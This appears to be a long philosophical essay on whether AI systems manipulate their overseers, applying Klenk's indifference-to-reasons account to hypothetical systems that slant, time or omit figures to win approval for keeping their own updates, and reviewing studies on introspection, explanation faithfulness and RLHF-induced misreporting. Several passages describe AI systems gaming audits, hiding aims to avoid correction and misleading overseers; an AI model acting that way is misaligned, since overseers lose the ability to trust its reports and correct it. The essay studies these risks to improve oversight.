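Two doubts about the indifference account would remain even if an AI system recognised every reason its overseer has. The account seems to condemn much influence that nobody minds, and to permit some that an overseer ought to fear.

### Selling, charm and job interviews

Klenk himself raises the doubt about harmless influence in *(Online) Manipulation*. Most sellers want a sale and do not aim to show buyers their reasons for buying, so many ordinary transactions count as manipulation on his definition. A friend who is charming because she wants a lift to the airport also counts as manipulating, as does a father who gets a toddler into her coat with a silly song.

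Klenk uses the example of a job candidate in a good suit to show that a rival view forbids too much, but the candidate seems to count as manipulative under Klenk's own view too. He wants the panel to think well of him, and he chose the suit because suits make a good impression. The suit may give the panel a reason of sorts, by showing that he takes the job seriously, but he would presumably have worn it even if the panel could learn nothing from it.

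Klenk replies that "manipulation" in his sense is not a term of blame. An influence either is manipulative or isn't, but whether it is wrong depends on the context. In his 2021 preprint, he says it is wrong when the norms of the situation call for persuasion instead. Lovers and bantering friends can manipulate each other without doing anything wrong, and parents can do the same to small children. Klenk thinks his account explains why parents should do it less as their children become better able to respond to reasons.

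This position is consistent, and it fits his separation of what manipulation is from when it is wrong. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to a similar move by people who define manipulation as bypassing reason. It argues that a morally neutral definition only moves the problem, because we then want to know what distinguishes the immoral cases from the rest. A designer has to answer that question before releasing a product, even if a philosopher can leave it for another paper.

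### What the reply costs an AI

A designer could avoid the question by forbidding an AI to manipulate anyone in Klenk's sense. The AI would have to give up nearly all influence other than persuasion. It could not tell a joke to cheer up a user, or choose a soothing tone for someone in a panic, unless it was trying to show them a reason to feel better. It could praise a beginner's first program for its merits, but not just to encourage her to continue.

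Klenk warns that broad definitions of manipulation burden designers with too many requirements, and he criticizes a 2021 paper by Kenton and colleagues on this ground. They chose a wide definition because catching more kinds of influence should make a system safer, but they conceded that it might be too wide. Klenk also admits that, on his own account, generative AI might necessarily be manipulative. The account would then be useless for telling good systems from bad ones.

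The alternative is to let the AI manipulate people when the manipulation does not matter, which requires a further theory of when it does. Gorin sketches part of one. He imagines a doctor treating a severely depressed patient who cannot bring herself to make the decision she would endorse on reflection. The doctor presents the odds in whichever way will tip her towards it. Gorin calls this manipulation but sees nothing wrong with it, because the patient is not responding well to reasons at the moment and has good reasons, from her own point of view, for the choice. To apply this theory, an AI would have to know what the patient has good reason to do, but a value-light standard is supposed to avoid requiring that kind of knowledge. The AI might also decide that an overseer who wants to shut it down is not responding well to reasons.

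Klenk's separate account of *being* manipulated, which requires that an injustice explain the person's behaviour, could serve as another such theory. Klenk considers the objection that some manipulated behaviour involves no injustice, as when someone sulks to get a partner's attention or flirts to make someone desire them. He answers that the injustice need not be glaring. An AI using this theory would therefore have to detect quite slight injustices in ordinary life.

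Consent looks more manageable, because an AI can find out what a user has agreed to without judging whether it is good for her. Klenk asks, without deciding, whether it would be acceptable for people to choose a health assistant that uses effective but manipulative tactics. But the AI would also have to understand the limits of such an agreement. A user who lets an assistant shame her about her meals has not agreed to let it shame her into renewing her subscription.

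Designers could also limit the ban by subject, forbidding all manipulation that bears on decisions about the AI itself, such as whether to keep an update or shut the system down, and applying looser rules elsewhere. The AI would need to identify the decisions that concern it, but that is a question of fact. The limit would not prevent all influence on those decisions, since an overseer who has enjoyed a system's jokes for a year may be reluctant to switch it off. The ban covers the jokes if the system tells them to create that reluctance, but not if it tells them only to cheer her up, although the effect on her may be the same.

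### A system that screens its messages and then maximises approval

The account may also permit too much. In the earlier example, a system wants its overseer to keep an update. It can send message A, which gives all the error rates and has a 55 percent chance of approval; message B, which gives only a rate that improved (70 percent); or message C, which is timed so that she approves without reading (85 percent). Suppose that designers who have read Klenk add a filter that removes every message that reveals no reason, and the system sends the most effective message left. The filter removes C, so the system sends B.

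B reveals a genuine reason to keep the update. If it had revealed none, the screen would have removed it and the system would not have sent it. The screen would have done so even if B had kept its 70 percent chance of approval, so the system passes both the simple counterfactual test and the improved one. The system also doesn't meet Klenk's original definition of a manipulator, which requires disregard for whether the message reveals reasons. Yet the overseer never learns that one of the error rates got worse.

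The original definition allows selective persuasion because it mentions only reasons *for* whatever the influencer wants the target to do, think or feel, not reasons against it. The omission is probably deliberate, since Klenk doesn't ask the marketer with the medicine poster to mention side effects. But it fits badly with the preprint, where he describes the manipulator as someone who doesn't care whether her method helps the target to "adequately assess her situation". He treats this as equivalent to not caring whether the method reveals reasons. The two are different, because someone who has heard one good reason for a decision and none against it may be unable to assess it adequately.

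A small change to one of Gorin's cases makes it a human counterpart of the screening system. James will inherit money when his cousin Jacques dies. Jacques believes that life would have no meaning without God, and that a meaningless life is not worth continuing. James finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques, who thinks them over and kills himself. In the changed version, James screens out every bad argument, chooses among the rest for their effect, and leaves out any argument that life could be worth living without God.

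Designers can easily build a system of this kind, perhaps without meaning to. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), researchers instructed a model to persuade another party of a claim, telling it that "your only instrument of influence is information" and that its utility was highest if the other party ended up believing the claim. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) examined more than 466,000 checkable claims that AI models made in 91,000 persuasive conversations. The models were most persuasive when their messages contained many such claims. The number of claims accounted for about half of the explainable variation in persuasion due to factors such as model size, further training and prompting. A system trained only to persuade may therefore learn to supply many reasons, and anyone who checked whether its messages contained reasons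 could easily conclude that it cared about them.

### Requiring reasons on both sides

An influencer can exploit this gap even with good intentions. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna, who wants to persuade Bob of her strongly pro-choice view of abortion. She deliberately leaves out some facts about fetal development that Bob would probably, and in her view wrongly, count against it. Breakey calls this rational manipulation. Anna believes her conclusion and offers sound arguments for it, but Bob presumably wants to decide based on everything he would consider relevant, and he hasn't agreed to let her choose for him. His new belief is also fragile, because he may come across the missing facts later and stop trusting her.

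The obvious repair is to require that an influencer choose a means of influence in order to reveal the reasons against the desired action as well as those for it. Both Anna and the system that sends B fail this requirement. Breakey's version requires little knowledge, since Anna has to know only which facts Bob might find relevant, not whether he is right. She doesn't have to search her memory for such facts. She may put her best arguments first, and may leave out objections when time is short, though that excuse is weaker in a long discussion. She may not put a fact in the fine print to keep him from noticing it. An AI could follow the same rules by predicting what its overseer would count against a proposal.

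The repair also broadens the account, so that it counts ordinary one-sided persuasion as manipulation. A friend who urges you to see a film without mentioning that it lasts three hours has not given you both sides, and neither has a barrister or a shop assistant. Breakey avoids this result by adding that there is no rational manipulation if the target has compelling reason to expect one-sided arguments. Jurors, for example, know that the rules of evidence keep some facts from them, and customers know that salespeople are trying to sell them something.

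This suggests that an AI could warn people instead of giving them both sides. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested such warnings. A general one told participants that language models may present information selectively and emphasise one side of an issue. A more specific one also told them which way the AI had been instructed to persuade them. Such a warning is useful to a voter, who can look for the other side elsewhere. But an overseer may have nowhere else to look if the system holds the test results. If she knows that the system reports only good news, she can guess from a short report that something got worse, but not what or by how much.

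### Explaining the choice between messages

An influencer who gives both sides still has to choose how to present them. For example, a doctor who gives both the survival rate and the death rate has to give one first.

A different repair deals with this by requiring that what the messages reveal also explain the choice among them. Klenk's later wording supports this requirement, since in *Rethinking Manipulation* he asks whether revealing reasons plays "a decisive role" in the choice of influence. The screening system fails the requirement because it prefers B to A for the extra 15 points of approval.

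But this repair is not enough if "reasons" still means only reasons for what the influencer wants. Suppose the system has two more messages, D and E. D gives every rate that improved and omits the one that got worse. It has a 68 percent chance of approval. E gives the same figures as A but puts the bad one in a footnote on the last page. It has a 65 percent chance. D best reveals the reasons for approval, since nothing in it distracts from them.

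| Rule the system follows | Message it sends | What it must know |
|---|---|---|
| Remove messages that reveal no reason for approval, then maximise approval | B | Which facts favour the update |
| Remove messages that omit reasons on either side, then maximise approval | E | Which facts the overseer might count for or against the update |
| Send the message that best reveals the reasons for approval | D | Which facts favour the update, and how well she will understand each message |
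| Send the message that best reveals the reasons on both sides | A | Which facts she might count for or against the update, and how well she will understand each message |

Only the last rule produces the full report, and it requires the most knowledge. Comparing A with B is easy because A contains everything in B and more, so A reveals at least as much however one weighs the facts, provided the overseer can take it all in. Comparison is harder when each message contains something the other lacks, because the system then has to rank the facts. It also has to rank them when the overseer has little time.

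A system also needs a rule for choosing between equally clear reports. Suppose an overseer approves 63 percent of proposals after reading a report that opens with the good news, and 60 percent after reading an equally clear one that opens with the bad news. If the system breaks ties in favour of approval, it will gain three approvals in every hundred decisions that reasons don't explain. It can avoid this by choosing at random, which requires no knowledge of values.

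### Mixed motives

Most people and systems that influence others have more than one motive. The account allows the system to want its update to survive, just as it allows the marketer to want her profit, as long as the system chooses its messages to reveal reasons. The case is harder when the system chooses a message partly to inform and partly to win approval.

Suppose the system gives each message a score

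$$R + \lambda P$$

where *R* measures how well the message reveals the reasons on both sides, from 0 to 1, *P* is its chance of approval, and *λ* is how much approval counts. Let *R* be 1 for A, 0.9 for E, 0.6 for D, 0.4 for B and 0 for C. If *λ* is 2, the scores are 2.1 for A, 2.2 for E, 1.96 for D, 1.8 for B and 1.7 for C. The system sends E. Its aim to inform is strong enough to keep it from omitting the bad figure, but too weak to keep the figure out of a footnote.

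Lowering *λ* reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. At 0.5, the system sends A, but it would still give up a little clarity for a large enough gain in approval. Whether it manipulates depends on how one reads "decisive role", because the aim to reveal reasons decides between E and B, and the wish for approval decides between E and A. A strict reading, on which approval must not decide anything, seems right for an AI that reports to overseers. Otherwise the system could slant every report slightly, and no single report would be slanted enough for anyone to object.

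The effect on the audience does not show which motive was at work. *Just the Facts* (2026) varied the instructions given to an AI that discussed conspiracy theories with people. One version had no instruction to persuade but could still offer facts and counterarguments. It lowered belief by 11.6 points on average, with no detectable difference from the version that was trying to persuade. Another version, which tried to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, lowered belief by only 3.8 points. Informing and persuading probably called for much the same messages here, because the facts about most conspiracy theories point in one direction. The two aims call for different messages when some of the facts are unwelcome to the persuader, as with the update.

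### The sincere persuader who nearly always wins

Now suppose *λ* is zero. The system chooses every message to reveal the reasons on both sides and gives no weight to whether the overseer approves. But it believes in its proposals, says so, and is much better at explaining them than she is at finding objections, so she nearly always agrees. Under the indifference account, this system is not manipulative, even though it may be as hard to resist as the persuasive AI that worried Armstrong.

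Breakey argues that superior reasoning gives nobody the right to run another person's life, and quotes George Tsai's remark that it can matter to have a choice "count as 'one's own'". But his complaint is about suppressed evidence, so it doesn't apply to a system that persuades sincerely and suppresses nothing. The encyclopedia article judges it excessive but not manipulative to keep offering rational arguments to someone who has made clear that they don't want them. The same seems true of the system's sincere persuasion, so the account is probably right not to call it manipulation.

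The overseer is at risk because the system may be sincerely wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 proposals are bad. When the system sends plain reports, she rejects 6 of the bad proposals and 18 of the 90 good ones. When it argues for its proposals as well as it can, she rejects 1 bad proposal and 4 good ones. Her total mistakes fall from 22 to 13, but she approves 9 bad proposals instead of 4, and an overseer's main purpose is to stop bad proposals.

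*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that AI persuaded people of true claims more easily than false ones only in some circumstances. When an AI gave people only a hint, they were as likely to move from a true claim to a false one as the reverse. True claims did better when the AI and the person had a conversation. The study adds that people with little initial confidence may be easy to sway either way, and that people probably tend to consult AI about questions they feel unsure about. Overseers will often be in that position when they assess a system that knows more than they do.

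Protecting them requires a rule separate from the ban on manipulation. Designers could have the system report on proposals about itself without recommending anything, or have the overseer record her own view before she hears its argument. The system can follow either rule without knowing what she values. But if the rule restores the results of plain reports, it stops five more bad proposals but also blocks fourteen good ones. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm a bad proposal does, and the designers have to judge that harm in advance if they don't want the system to judge it.

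## Whether an AI could audit its own aims

In an invented example, one can stipulate how much weight a system gives to approval, but nobody can read such a number off a real language model, which may not have aims in the sense that people do. The indifference account is useful as a rule for AI only if something explains why a system chose one message over another and somebody can find out what that is. The system itself is an obvious candidate to find out, because it is present at every choice.

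### Aims without intentions

Klenk describes web-design tools that keep whatever works and so end up with tricks that nobody intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether an algorithm like this manipulates people. One could answer yes, because manipulation requires no state of mind, or no, because it requires intent. The encyclopedia expects many readers to dislike both answers. A compromise is to say that technologies manipulate only in a looser sense, or that their influence merely resembles manipulation. On Klenk's view, the algorithm really manipulates people to the extent that it operates without concern for how its influence works. One could also blame a designer who intended no manipulation but took too little care to prevent it.

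Klenk's view makes sense only if something without intentions can have or lack the right aim. He argues that it can, on a functional reading of "aim". We say that animals have goals and simple tools have purposes, without supposing that the tools intend anything. Klenk applies this reading to recommender systems, which choose what a platform shows each user. The "watch next video" prompt might have the function of keeping people watching. It may offer a video that gives a viewer excellent reasons to change her vote. But if the system offers that video because it holds people's attention, the prompt is still manipulative, because its function is not to reveal reasons.

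Under the functional reading, we look at how a system came to choose a message, which is where Klenk thinks the evidence lies. The sentence "you promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or a harmless conversation, so a filter that checks only the words often can't distinguish the two.

An AI that wants to govern its own messages by the simpler standard of indifference to reasons needs to know what it chose them for. Looking only at the people affected avoids the question of aims. Klenk does this in a separate account of being manipulated, which depends on a theory of injustice. He argues that people can end up manipulated by technology that has no agency, and he raises the possibility even for road underpasses built so low that some groups could not reach the beach.

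### What training on approval explains

Developers commonly train language models on human approval. People write sample answers for the model to imitate, then rank the answers it produces. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and the first is then trained further to produce answers that the second scores highly. If the function of a choice is whatever training selected it for, then the function of every answer is to win approval. The model explains photosynthesis the way it does because people ranked similar answers highly, so even a correct explanation would be manipulative. This is one way to reach the conclusion Klenk feared, that generative AI might be manipulative by nature.

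That conclusion treats two explanations as one. Suppose a school renews teachers' contracts based on their pupils' ratings. One teacher gets high ratings because she wants her pupils to understand and is good at helping them. Another gets them by giving high marks. The ratings explain why both teachers still work at the school, but not why the first one drew a diagram. She drew it to help her pupils see how a lens works, and she would have drawn it even if they disliked diagrams.

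Likewise, training on approval explains why a model has certain dispositions, and those dispositions explain why it sends a particular message. Klenk's functional reading doesn't settle which explanation counts. The explanation from dispositions seems more useful to an overseer, because it predicts what the system will do when the message that would win her approval differs from the one that would inform her. The training history is still good evidence about which dispositions to suspect.

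Training on approval could produce an aim to reveal reasons if raters mostly approve of answers that helped them see something. A disposition to explain will do well as long as raters can tell a real explanation from a pleasing one, but when they can't, a disposition to please will do better. Training may therefore produce a model that explains things when somebody can check and pleases people when nobody can. That would be bad for oversight, since an overseer relies on a system most for what she can't check herself.

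Developers could also ask the raters to mark manipulative answers, an option that Kenton and colleagues discussed in 2021. Klenk replies that people have a questionable record of noticing manipulation, and that their judgements about it sometimes differ strikingly from philosophical accounts. Training on the raters' marks would mostly remove the kinds of manipulation that the raters recognise.

### Whether a machine can aim to reveal reasons

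In 2021, Klenk raised a more basic doubt, writing that most artificially intelligent machines could not even comprehend causality, let alone what it is for one thing to be a reason for another. He saw this as "a principled obstacle for non-manipulative influence by machines." His examples were recommender systems, targeted advertising and apps that send notifications.

That description no longer fits the leading systems. Given the clinic's test results, a current language model can explain why the nine missed messages from second-language patients count against the update. It can also describe what would make them count for less, and how an overseer with different views about fairness might weigh them. This is most of the skill needed to reveal reasons, whether or not it amounts to understanding.

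Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, grants that larger models began to translate, summarise and reason without specific training for those tasks. He also notes that planning and the use of software tools now make models appear to pursue goals. He still declines to credit them with understanding or intentions, and asks whether a system that "merely simulates understanding" can ever permissibly influence people for their own good.

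His own functional reading suggests that a system can lack this understanding without being manipulative. A road sign understands nothing, yet its function is to show drivers a reason to slow down. If a system chooses its message based on whether the overseer will see the reasons for and against the update, then revealing reasons is a function of that choice. Permissible influence may also require a person who can answer for what the system does, among other things, but the indifference account doesn't.

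### An audit, step by step

The counterfactual test can be turned into a procedure that a system carries out before it sends a message. Suppose the clinic's system is about to recommend another update. It would go through five steps:

1. List the messages it could send, including different formats and times of day, and note which one it would choose.
2. Mark which messages reveal reasons to the overseer, and which reasons those are.
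3. Estimate each message's chance of winning approval.
4. Replace the chosen message with an empty version that has the same length, layout and tone but reveals nothing, and suppose that this version has the same chance of approval as the original.
5. Work out which message it would send now.

Suppose a system would send its overseer a one-page summary of test results, which has a 70 percent chance of approval, rather than a longer report with the same figures and a 60 percent chance. It then imagines that the summary has general assurances in place of the figures but the same chance of approval. If it would still send the summary, the 70 percent chance explains its choice. If it would switch to the longer report, the figures mattered to its choice.

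The chance of approval must stay fixed in step 4, as it does in the improved counterfactual test, and the original summary must come off the list. If it stayed, a system that aims only at approval would have two equally good options and might pick the informative one by chance.

Now suppose that two systems each go through 200 such trials, with invented results. System X keeps its choice in 85 percent of them, which means that it sends the empty version. System Y keeps its choice in only 10 percent. Before comparing them, one has to allow for chance, because language models often give different answers to the same question. Suppose that each system repeats its original choice 95 percent of the time when nobody has removed anything. Let $k_0$ be that rate and $k_1$ the rate after the reason has gone. The share of otherwise stable choices that the reason decided is roughly

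$$D = \frac{k_0 - k_1}{k_0}$$

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its choice when nothing changes | 95% | 95% |
| Keeps its choice when the reason is gone | 85% | 10% |
| Share of choices that the reason decided | 11% | 89% |

With 200 trials, chance could move the 85 and the 10 by about five points either way, so the difference between the systems is real. X mostly chooses messages for their effect, while Y mostly chooses them for what they reveal. But a system that screens out empty messages and then maximises approval would score as well as Y. To catch that system, the audit needs a reverse trial that changes the messages' chances of approval but not how much they reveal.

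Y's 10 percent amounts to 20 of the 200 trials, in which it would have sent an empty message. If these failures are scattered across all kinds of decisions, they may be slips. But suppose 40 of the trials concerned updates to Y itself, and 18 of the failures were among them. Y then fails 45 percent of those trials and about 1 percent of the others. An overseer who saw only the average would trust Y too much on decisions about its own updates.

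### The disclosure test in Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has adopted a much simpler test: it is a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would be unwilling to disclose. The test appears in the constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training.

This test works well against influence that depends on secrecy. A system that sends its request at 5:50 because the overseer approves things unread at that hour could hardly tell her the reason for the timing without spoiling the plan. The test is also quick and requires no list of candidate messages. It requires even less knowledge of values than the audit, because the system can apply it without deciding what counts as a reason.

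But some manipulators have nothing to hide. Klenk quotes a case of Gorin's in which Adams and Wilson are competing for a promotion and Wilson is a recovering alcoholic. Adams keeps drinking in front of Wilson, offers Wilson drinks, describes the pleasures of drunkenness, and makes no secret of why. Wilson eventually relapses and loses the promotion. Adams would pass a test of whether someone is willing to disclose their aims. So would a system that sends its careful overseer a full report only because full reports win her over, since it could admit this without much risk. The audit would catch the system, as long as the auditors hold her approval fixed.

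The disclosure test can also raise false alarms. A tactful teacher may choose a simple example because a pupil is slow to follow, and would be embarrassed to tell him why. She chose it to help him see the point, so her choice is not manipulative on the indifference account.

Another problem is that training can change a model's willingness to disclose. A model that learned to be comfortable admitting anything would never set off the warning. Designers could reduce this problem by requiring the model to actually disclose, in a line attached to each recommendation, why it chose that wording and that moment. The overseer could then judge the explanation, but it would help her only if it were true, and that depends on how much a model can know about its own choices.

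### Whether models can report their internal states

A model's account of its own thinking may be a plausible story learned from human writing. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether such accounts can be more than that by changing the internal states of several Claude models and asking them what they noticed. Lindsey first recorded a model's activations, the numbers that represent what it is processing, when someone asked it about a particular word. Lindsey then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern that represented that word, and added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an "injected thought" and, if so, what it was about.

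The model succeeded if it answered yes, identified the right concept, and reported noticing something before it had written the word for that concept. Without the last condition, a model could infer the injection from reading the word in its own answer. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the most favourable settings. In 100 trials without an injected thought, it never reported one. The injections did not make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so it wasn't just becoming agreeable.

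These results make a positive report much more informative than a negative one. Suppose that an experimenter injects a thought in half of all trials, and that the model reports it correctly 20 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm. When the model reports nothing correct, the chance that there was an injection is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 44\%$$

The model's silence lowers the probability only from 50 to 44 percent. If a system were equally poor at noticing that it was choosing messages to win approval, a report that it had found nothing would be almost worthless as evidence.

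In one failed trial, Lindsey injected the pattern for "ocean". The model denied detecting any thought and added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. An overseer has to worry about this kind of case, in which something plainly influences the answer while the model denies it. The models also needed prompting. Lindsey explained in the main question that researchers might inject a thought, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a later study of the same ability, does the same. When Lindsey asked only whether Opus 4.1 was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection.

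Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on aims. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation, where it made no sense, and the model called it an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the model's internal pattern for bread at an earlier point in the conversation, the model said it had meant to use the word. Its answer evidently depended on a record of its earlier internal state, which gives reason to hope that a model can consult its own intentions. But Lindsey had planted that record, and the model confidently claimed an intention it never had.

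Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and says that failures remain the norm. Anthropic has released much stronger models since these tests, and the most capable models Lindsey tested generally did best, so the rates may well have improved. But even a perfect score would not show that a model could audit its own aims. An audit requires knowing which of several active considerations decided a choice, which is harder than noticing that the concept of bread is active. Whenever the clinic's system writes a report, it will represent both the error rates and the overseer's likely reaction, and an audit would have to establish which of them determined what it sent.

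### Whether stated reasons match what drives an answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanations help others predict its answers. They reasoned that if an explanation describes what really drives a model's answers, reading it should improve predictions of what the model will do in similar cases. They gave 18 models short descriptions of, for example, a patient or an employee, and asked for a yes-or-no judgement with an explanation. Other models then predicted the answer for a similar case that differed in one or two features, once with the explanation and once without it.

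The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If predictors are right 70 percent of the time without an explanation and 79 percent with one, the gain is 9 out of a possible 30 points, or 30 percent. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 percent depending on the model. So every model's explanations contained information about how it decides, but none came close to a full account. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested a similar question on both human users and models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

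Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because a model that answers inconsistently can't be fully predictable. Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit for two models. For one of them, Qwen3-32B, predictors who knew its most likely answer to every question would have achieved a gain of about 78 percent, but with its explanations they achieved only about 36 percent. Most of the shortfall therefore came from what the explanations left out or got wrong.

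Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, the researchers asked GPT-5.2 about a car that would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight, and explained that when the numbers are equal it follows a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, which again killed the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved in much the same way. The explanation sounds sincere, and an overseer who read only the first answer would have had no reason to doubt it.

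Like the audit, this test changes one feature to see whether the choice follows the stated reason. The researchers caught the discrepancy because they had the model answer both versions rather than asking it how it would have answered.

The researchers also found that the explanations were least informative on moral dilemmas, where the average gain was 6 percent, compared with 43 percent on a set of diabetes cases. This matters for oversight because a report about whether a clinic should accept worse service for some patients resembles the dilemmas at least as much as the diagnoses. But the researchers found little sign that models were covering up prejudice. In a task about predicting people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when sex or race did. The models mostly seemed to have trouble explaining how they used the relevant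 facts.

That is only partly reassuring, because these models had no clear incentive to misreport anything. Mayne and colleagues leave open how reliable explanations would be if a model were actively trying to obscure its reasoning, and they warn that an average score can't provide the assurance that safety-critical uses may need. A system reporting on whether to keep its own update is one such use.

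### Where a self-audit goes wrong

Even a system that knows itself very well would audit its choices by its own idea of what counts as a reason. A system that gives promises no weight could therefore pass every trial and still leave promises out of its reports.

The result of an audit is also a message that is likely to influence the overseer. If the system tells her that it has checked its motives and found them sound, she may approve its proposal more readily and read the figures less carefully. A system that chooses messages to win approval would describe its audit with the same aim. Suppose system X reports that it "reconsidered its choice in a number of cases where the information changed". This is true, since it switched in 15 percent of those cases, but very misleading. Asking the system to audit that report would only produce another message of the same kind.

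Designers can limit this by restricting the audit's output to figures in a fixed table, which could go to someone other than the person who decides on the update. The system could still falsify the figures, but it could no longer choose how to present them.

The most serious difficulty arises when developers use the results in training. If they reward a system for switching away from empty messages, it may come to care more about revealing reasons, but it may also learn to recognise an audit. A list of messages with stipulated chances of approval is unlike anything in a clinic's ordinary work, so a system could learn to give the right answers in audits and carry on as before everywhere else. Mayne and colleagues occasionally saw signs that models knew they were being evaluated. Lindsey adds, more speculatively, that better introspection might help a model to deceive or scheme.

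Rewarding accurate self-description would be safer than rewarding good results. System X would then earn full marks for predicting that it will send the empty message 85 percent of the time, and would gain nothing by claiming to be like Y. Mayne and colleagues suggest that developers could similarly use their measure as a training incentive, and they cite several studies in which further training made models better at putting internal information into words. Rewarding accuracy removes the direct reward for looking innocent, but if developers then change any system that admits to indifference, a system that would rather keep its present aims still has a reason to hide them.

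### Checks from outside

The simplest improvement is to observe the system's choices as well as asking about them. Testers can build a simulated overseer who approves 70 percent of requests whether or not they contain figures, and let the system learn this from her past decisions. The system then doesn't have to imagine the situation. If system X predicts that it would switch to the informative report 90 percent of the time but keeps sending empty summaries, the mismatch is a warning, whether X is lying or wrong about its own behavior.

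People can also mark the reasons and write the empty versions of the messages themselves, since this is the step the system does worst. The testers then make a value judgement that the AI would otherwise make. Another AI model could help them with the volume of work, but it may have the same gaps if it was trained on similar data.

Outsiders may lose less than expected by not having access to a system's inner workings. Mayne and colleagues compared models' explanations of their own answers with explanations written by different models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better in every model family, which suggests that models have some private knowledge of themselves. But the advantage was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of gain. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was about 36 percent with their own explanations and 32 percent with an outsider's. Most of what made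 the explanations useful was available to a model that had seen only the question and the answer.

Researchers could also test a system's aims by intervening inside it. Lindsey's method involves adding a concept to a model's activations and observing what changes. In principle, researchers could find the pattern that represents the overseer's likely approval, weaken it, and see whether the system sends a different message. This test would not rely on the system's account of itself. It would be harder than finding the pattern for "bread", because even a candid system needs to represent how the overseer will react in order to explain things to her clearly, so weakening that pattern might change its message too.

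Developers can find evidence in their own records of what they rewarded, without any cooperation from the system. If they trained the clinic's system on approvals from raters who could not check its reports, they have good reason to suspect indifference before anyone runs an audit.

These checks must continue after the system goes into use. Klenk recalls an early Microsoft chatbot that worked well at first but went wrong as it adapted to what users told it, and he cites the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, who argues for monitoring systems long after they are designed. Overseers will find this difficult because the most important decisions are rare. If updates to the clinic's system come up twice a month, two years will provide only 48 of them. Testers will have to invent most of their trials, and a system that can distinguish invented decisions from real ones could pass them all.

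## What current tests and rules for AI measure

Researchers already test AI systems for manipulation, and lawmakers and developers have written rules against it. These tests and rules mostly cover false claims, suspicious tactics or harmful results, because these are easier to observe than a system's reason for choosing one message over another. Such a test can still be useful if what it measures usually accompanies indifference to reasons.

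### An index of indifference to truth

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether language models show the disregard for truth that Frankfurt called bullshit. Their approach resembles Klenk's functional reading because they examined which outcomes a system prioritises and left aside whether it has a mind like ours.

Their Bullshit Index compares what a model believes with what it tells people. To estimate a belief, the researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question and record the probability *p* that it gives to a statement being true. Another model then reads what the first one told a user and records whether it claimed that the statement was true. Over many statements, the index is

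$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims, *μ*₁ is its average belief in the statements it claimed were true, *μ*₀ is its average belief in those it claimed were false, *σ* is the standard deviation of its beliefs, and *q* is the share of statements it claimed were true.

Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 (the numbers are invented). If it tells users that only the first two are true, *r* is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it says that only the first and third are true, the index rises to 0.86. If it says that only the last two are true, it lies every time, but the index falls back to 0.01. Liang and colleagues intended this result, because a consistent liar pays as much attention to the truth as an honest speaker.

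In the main experiment, a customer asks a shopping assistant which of three products has a certain feature. The customer sees only the prices, while the assistant has a private list of features. The researchers edited this list so that the cheapest product had the feature, lacked it, or had no entry for it. They compared two small open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, with versions trained further on human feedback that rewarded immediate satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b told the customer that the cheapest product had the feature.

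| What the assistant's list showed | Before training on feedback | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama-2-7b changed similarly, with its index rising from 0.38 to 0.67. Liang and colleagues found that the models had become less committed to reporting the facts, though not much more confused about them. In one case, a customer wanted a television with an OLED display, and the list did not give the display type for two of the three sets. Before the training, the assistant said that this information was missing, but afterwards it suggested that both sets could offer deeper blacks and more vibrant colours.

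*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues more broadly that training on human feedback makes models indifferent to truth by design, because it rewards qualities such as fluency and tone that do not depend on truth. The claim is too general, since raters who can check an answer will often mark down a false one. The shopping experiment shows what can happen when training rewards how satisfied people are before they find out what they bought.

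The models in that experiment are also small and old by current standards. Liang and colleagues report much higher scores for two larger models, GPT-4o-mini (0.952) and GPT-4o (0.987), on a set of consultancy scenarios. These scores are hard to interpret because the researchers calculated them only from scenarios in which the assistant had bad news to disclose. A candid model would believe and disclose the bad news nearly every time. Its beliefs and claims would then vary so little that a few random slips could push the index close to 1. The scores also don't match the correlations printed beside them. A correlation of −0.48 would give GPT-4o-mini an index of 0.52, so a decimal point is probably misplaced.

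### Where truth and reasons come apart

A system that optimizes only for approval will neglect both truth and reasons when neither affects approval. A high index is therefore a good reason for suspicion, though a low one offers little reassurance.

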